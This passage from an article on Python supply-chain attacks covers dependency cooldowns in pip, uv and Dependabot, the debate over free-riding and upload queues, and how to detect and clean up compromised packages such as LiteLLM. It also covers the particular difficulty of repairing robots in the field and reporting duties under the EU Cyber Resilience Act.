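PyPI can also quarantine a project automatically after enough reports from trusted researchers, as it did with Telnyx. The quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM, so automation was not faster in this case, possibly because the system had to wait for more reports. The main advantage of automation is that it works at night and at weekends. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still had only one full-time safety engineer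 in 2026, supported by volunteer administrators.

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It dealt with 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took 4 days. These times are measured from when someone reports a package, so a package that nobody suspects can stay available for much longer.

### Which attacks a release delay would have avoided

A release delay, often called a dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore each new version until it has been public for a set time. The user hopes somebody will find a malicious release before the wait ends.

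A one-day delay would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of Ultralytics, Telnyx and LiteLLM, including the signed October release. For torchtriton, a delay of one or three days would have protected only people who installed the nightly build early in the five-day period, while a seven-day delay would have protected everyone. None of these delays would have helped with XZ Utils, whose backdoor stayed hidden for about five weeks. The ROS case can't be tested this way.

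Woodruff reached a similar conclusion from ten attacks in 2024 and 2025, including those on XZ Utils and Ultralytics. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that the attackers usually had less than a week before they were detected, and that Woodruff estimated that waiting seven days to adopt new releases would cut exposure by 80 to 90%. Woodruff's sample and the table above include only detected attacks, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

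PyPI's response times suggest that a one-day wait is a little short as a general rule. In 2025, about 8% of reports took longer than a day to handle, not counting the time before the first report. A three-day wait covers most cases, and seven days allows more time for a slow discovery like torchtriton's.

Both of the main Python installers support a delay. According to Willison, uv has accepted a relative period such as "three days" since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025. pip gained a fixed cut-off date in version 26.0 and a relative period in version 26.1, released in April 2026. These settings, adapted from PyPI's guidance, make each installer wait three days:

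```toml
# uv, in pyproject.toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip 26.1 or later, in pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

PyPI recommends setting the delay for a whole machine so that it applies to every install. Both installers depend on the registry for each file's upload time, so users should test the setting with any private registry that might omit it.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has let projects delay those proposals since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had adopted the delay by the end of April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one. A repository can set a separate delay for each kind of package,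 such as Python or JavaScript, and the researchers counted each setting separately. Of the general delays, 64.3% were seven days.

The researchers also found a repository whose delay had no effect because its maintainers had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, and Dependabot treated the missing value as zero. A team that adopts a delay should therefore check that it holds back new releases.

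Dependabot now waits by default, as GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains. The wait is three days, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, which quotes GitHub as saying that the delay "pushes you past the window where most of these attacks live". The change protects projects that update through Dependabot, but not people who run `pip install` without a fixed version, as roughly half of LiteLLM's users did in March.

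### Malicious code that a delay does not hold back

Delaying the installation of new versions works only if the malicious code arrives as a new version. It would not have stopped the attack on Trivy, where the attackers moved existing version tags, and it doesn't cover Docker tags that move automatically. A user who pulled LiteLLM's `main-stable` image during the few hours it was malicious on 21 October would have received the attacker's code, whatever delay they had set in pip.

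Until July 2026, an attacker could also have added a malicious file to an old, trusted PyPI release, though PyPI knew of no attacker who had done so. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that maintainers sometimes added files to support a new version of Python, but that people at a packaging summit thought it acceptable to require a new release for this.

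During those 14 days, the delays in pip and uv should still help, because they are based on each file's upload time rather than the age of the release.

### If everyone waits, who will notice?

Software developer Cal Paterson objected in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026) that release delays work only if somebody else installs the new version first. Paterson regards people without a delay as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and doubts that a whole community can rely on delays.

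Woodruff answers that users mainly rely on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly and don't need to wait for a victim. Some people will also always want the newest version. His answer is persuasive for malware that a scanner can recognise, but weaker for Ultralytics, XZ Utils and the March release of LiteLLM, where someone noticed odd behaviour on a machine in normal use. As more people delay updates, there will be fewer chances for accidental discovery, and scanners will have to run packages in realistic conditions to compensate.

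Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. PyPI would hold every new release for a set period, during which scanners and volunteers could inspect it, and would notify the project's maintainers. This would protect users who have never heard of release delays. The notification could be especially useful against stolen credentials. LiteLLM's malicious October release, for example, appeared at about 4:40 a.m. in California, and even a one-day queue would have given the staff time to see the notification and cancel the release.

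Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. A reader commented under Brockmeier's article that someone who maintains several libraries that depend on one another might have to wait for each to clear the queue before finishing the next. Other readers suggested letting people request a new version explicitly, which would make the queue work much like a release delay that is on by default.

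PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April. ROS's testing repository already does something similar for official packages, although nobody has to inspect them there.

### Do delays hold back security fixes?

A delay can also leave a known vulnerability unpatched for longer. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, so that users learn of urgent fixes and can install them early. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. In pip and uv, a user can set the delay to zero for a single install, preferably naming the exact version so that no other new release is installed.

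If security fixes are exempt from the delay, attackers might avoid it by labelling a malicious release as a fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this risk is. One pointed out that anyone can request a vulnerability number, while another replied that a public security notice would draw attention to the release, which an attacker would want to avoid. The exemption is therefore safest if it requires an advisory reviewed by someone outside the project.

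A few days' wait before installing a fix is often short compared with the time it takes to produce the fix. LeRobot's developers, for example, knew of the pickle flaw for about six months before the release that was meant to fix it, so waiting three more days would have added very little. But if a program is open to the internet, attackers may start exploiting a flaw within hours of the fix's release, so the operator should install it at once.

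A vague habit of avoiding new versions can do more harm than a fixed delay before upgrading. After the March attack, FutureSearch became cautious about new versions of LiteLLM. On 4 June it upgraded to a version that was not the newest. A security feature in that version removed the labels FutureSearch used to bill customers, so it charged almost nobody for six and a half days. LiteLLM's developers had removed the feature on 12 May, but FutureSearch admits that its habit kept it from looking at the release with the fix. A rule of waiting three or seven days after a release would probably have let it choose that one.

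### Finding and isolating affected machines

Once a malicious release becomes known, users of the package have to find out who installed it. LiteLLM suggested running `pip show litellm` to check the version, but with version 1.82.8 this would usually have run the malware again. It is safer to use an ordinary file command to list the folder of installed packages, where pip creates a folder with the version in its name, such as `litellm-1.82.8.dist-info`.

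The malware may remain on a machine after the package is gone. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists the March malware's background service at `~/.config/systemd/user/sysmon.service` and the program itself in `~/.config/sysmon/`. Either file is a strong sign of infection, but a machine with neither may still have been compromised, because the theft could have succeeded before the service was installed.

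Build pipelines need a separate search. They often run on temporary machines that no longer exist by the time anyone looks, so the job logs may be the only evidence. LiteLLM published scripts that search past GitHub and GitLab jobs for the malicious versions. By default the scripts cover only the current day, so anyone who runs them later has to enter the date of the attack. A company that keeps software bills of materials can search those as well.

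The next step is to disconnect affected machines from the network, which stops further theft and blocks new commands from the attacker. It is best to leave the disk unchanged until someone has copied it, because the copy may show which files the malware could read.

### Replacing credentials and rebuilding

Users should then assume that the attacker has every secret the machine could reach, including those in environment variables, settings files and connected password stores. Martin reports that after the October attack, LiteLLM told affected users to change every password and access key the computer could reach. Users should do this quickly because the attacker was testing stolen credentials the same day. They should start with credentials that can publish software or create other credentials, since these allow the attacker to reach more people or get back in.

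Creating a new key isn't enough, because the old one usually works until someone revokes it. Both steps should happen on a clean machine, and the new keys should go only to clean machines. Otherwise the malware can steal them too.

The Korean account *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises deleting the October release's malicious files before using pip to install the clean version 1.106.2. If a user ran pip first, the startup files would run the malware again.

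After the March attack, a participant in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* suggested publishing a clean LiteLLM release with a higher version number, so that affected users could fix the problem with an ordinary upgrade. This would have replaced the malicious package quickly, but it would not have removed the background service or replaced the stolen keys. Users might also have assumed that the upgrade fixed everything.

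Rebuilding the machine is safer than trying to remove every malicious file. The rebuild should use an operating-system image from before the attack and a lock file whose versions and hashes someone has checked. The pip download cache, private registries and Docker images also need checking, because any of them could still contain the malicious release after PyPI has removed it.

### Why robots in the field are harder to repair

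A company can replace an infected cloud server in minutes, but an infected robot may be in a customer's factory, on a farm or under water. Somebody also has to bring the robot to a safe stop before cutting its connection, because a robot that loses contact with its controller may stop in a dangerous position or keep carrying out its last command.

Some robots are offline for weeks, and the operator can't inspect them remotely or send them a fix until they reconnect. Malware can't send out stolen data while a robot is offline, but it could send the data once the robot reconnects. The operator should therefore examine the robot before it goes back on the normal network.

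Old system images can bring the malware back. A manufacturer often installs the same image on many robots and keeps a copy for repairs. If someone built that image while a malicious release was available, a factory reset will reinstall the release long after PyPI has removed it. An image from well before the attack avoids this but may contain known vulnerabilities or an expired ROS signing key.

Credentials that robots share are also slow to replace. A stolen SROS 2 keystore, for example, affects every robot that accepts its credentials. If the operator updates the robots one at a time, those with new credentials may not be able to communicate with the rest, so the operator may have to stop the whole fleet.

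Safety certification can add further delay, because changing software that was covered by a safety assessment may require new tests or a new assessment. Restoring the exact version that was assessed is usually easier to justify than installing a newer one. Manufacturers can reduce this delay by putting the emergency stop and speed limits on a separate safety controller, which a change to the ROS computer doesn't affect.

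### What robot makers must report in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems in their digital products. It applies to most robots sold in the EU, including those already on the market. Some products covered by other EU rules, such as medical devices, are exempt, so the Act would not normally apply to a surgical robot.

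The Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it has led or could lead to malicious code running in the product or on its users' systems. A manufacturer that shipped a robot with a compromised version of LiteLLM would therefore probably have to report it, even if the robot never moved unexpectedly. An infected office laptop would not automatically count as a severe incident, but it might if it held the key used to sign the robot's updates.

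The manufacturer reports to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The deadlines are:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
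| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the harm. It can't leave this to the developers of the compromised package, because volunteers who publish free code outside a business are not manufacturers under the Act. It also gets no extra time for robots that are offline or awaiting a new safety assessment. The manufacturer can send the early warning before the repair is ready, but it needs to know which software is on its robots to judge within a day whether the incident affects them.
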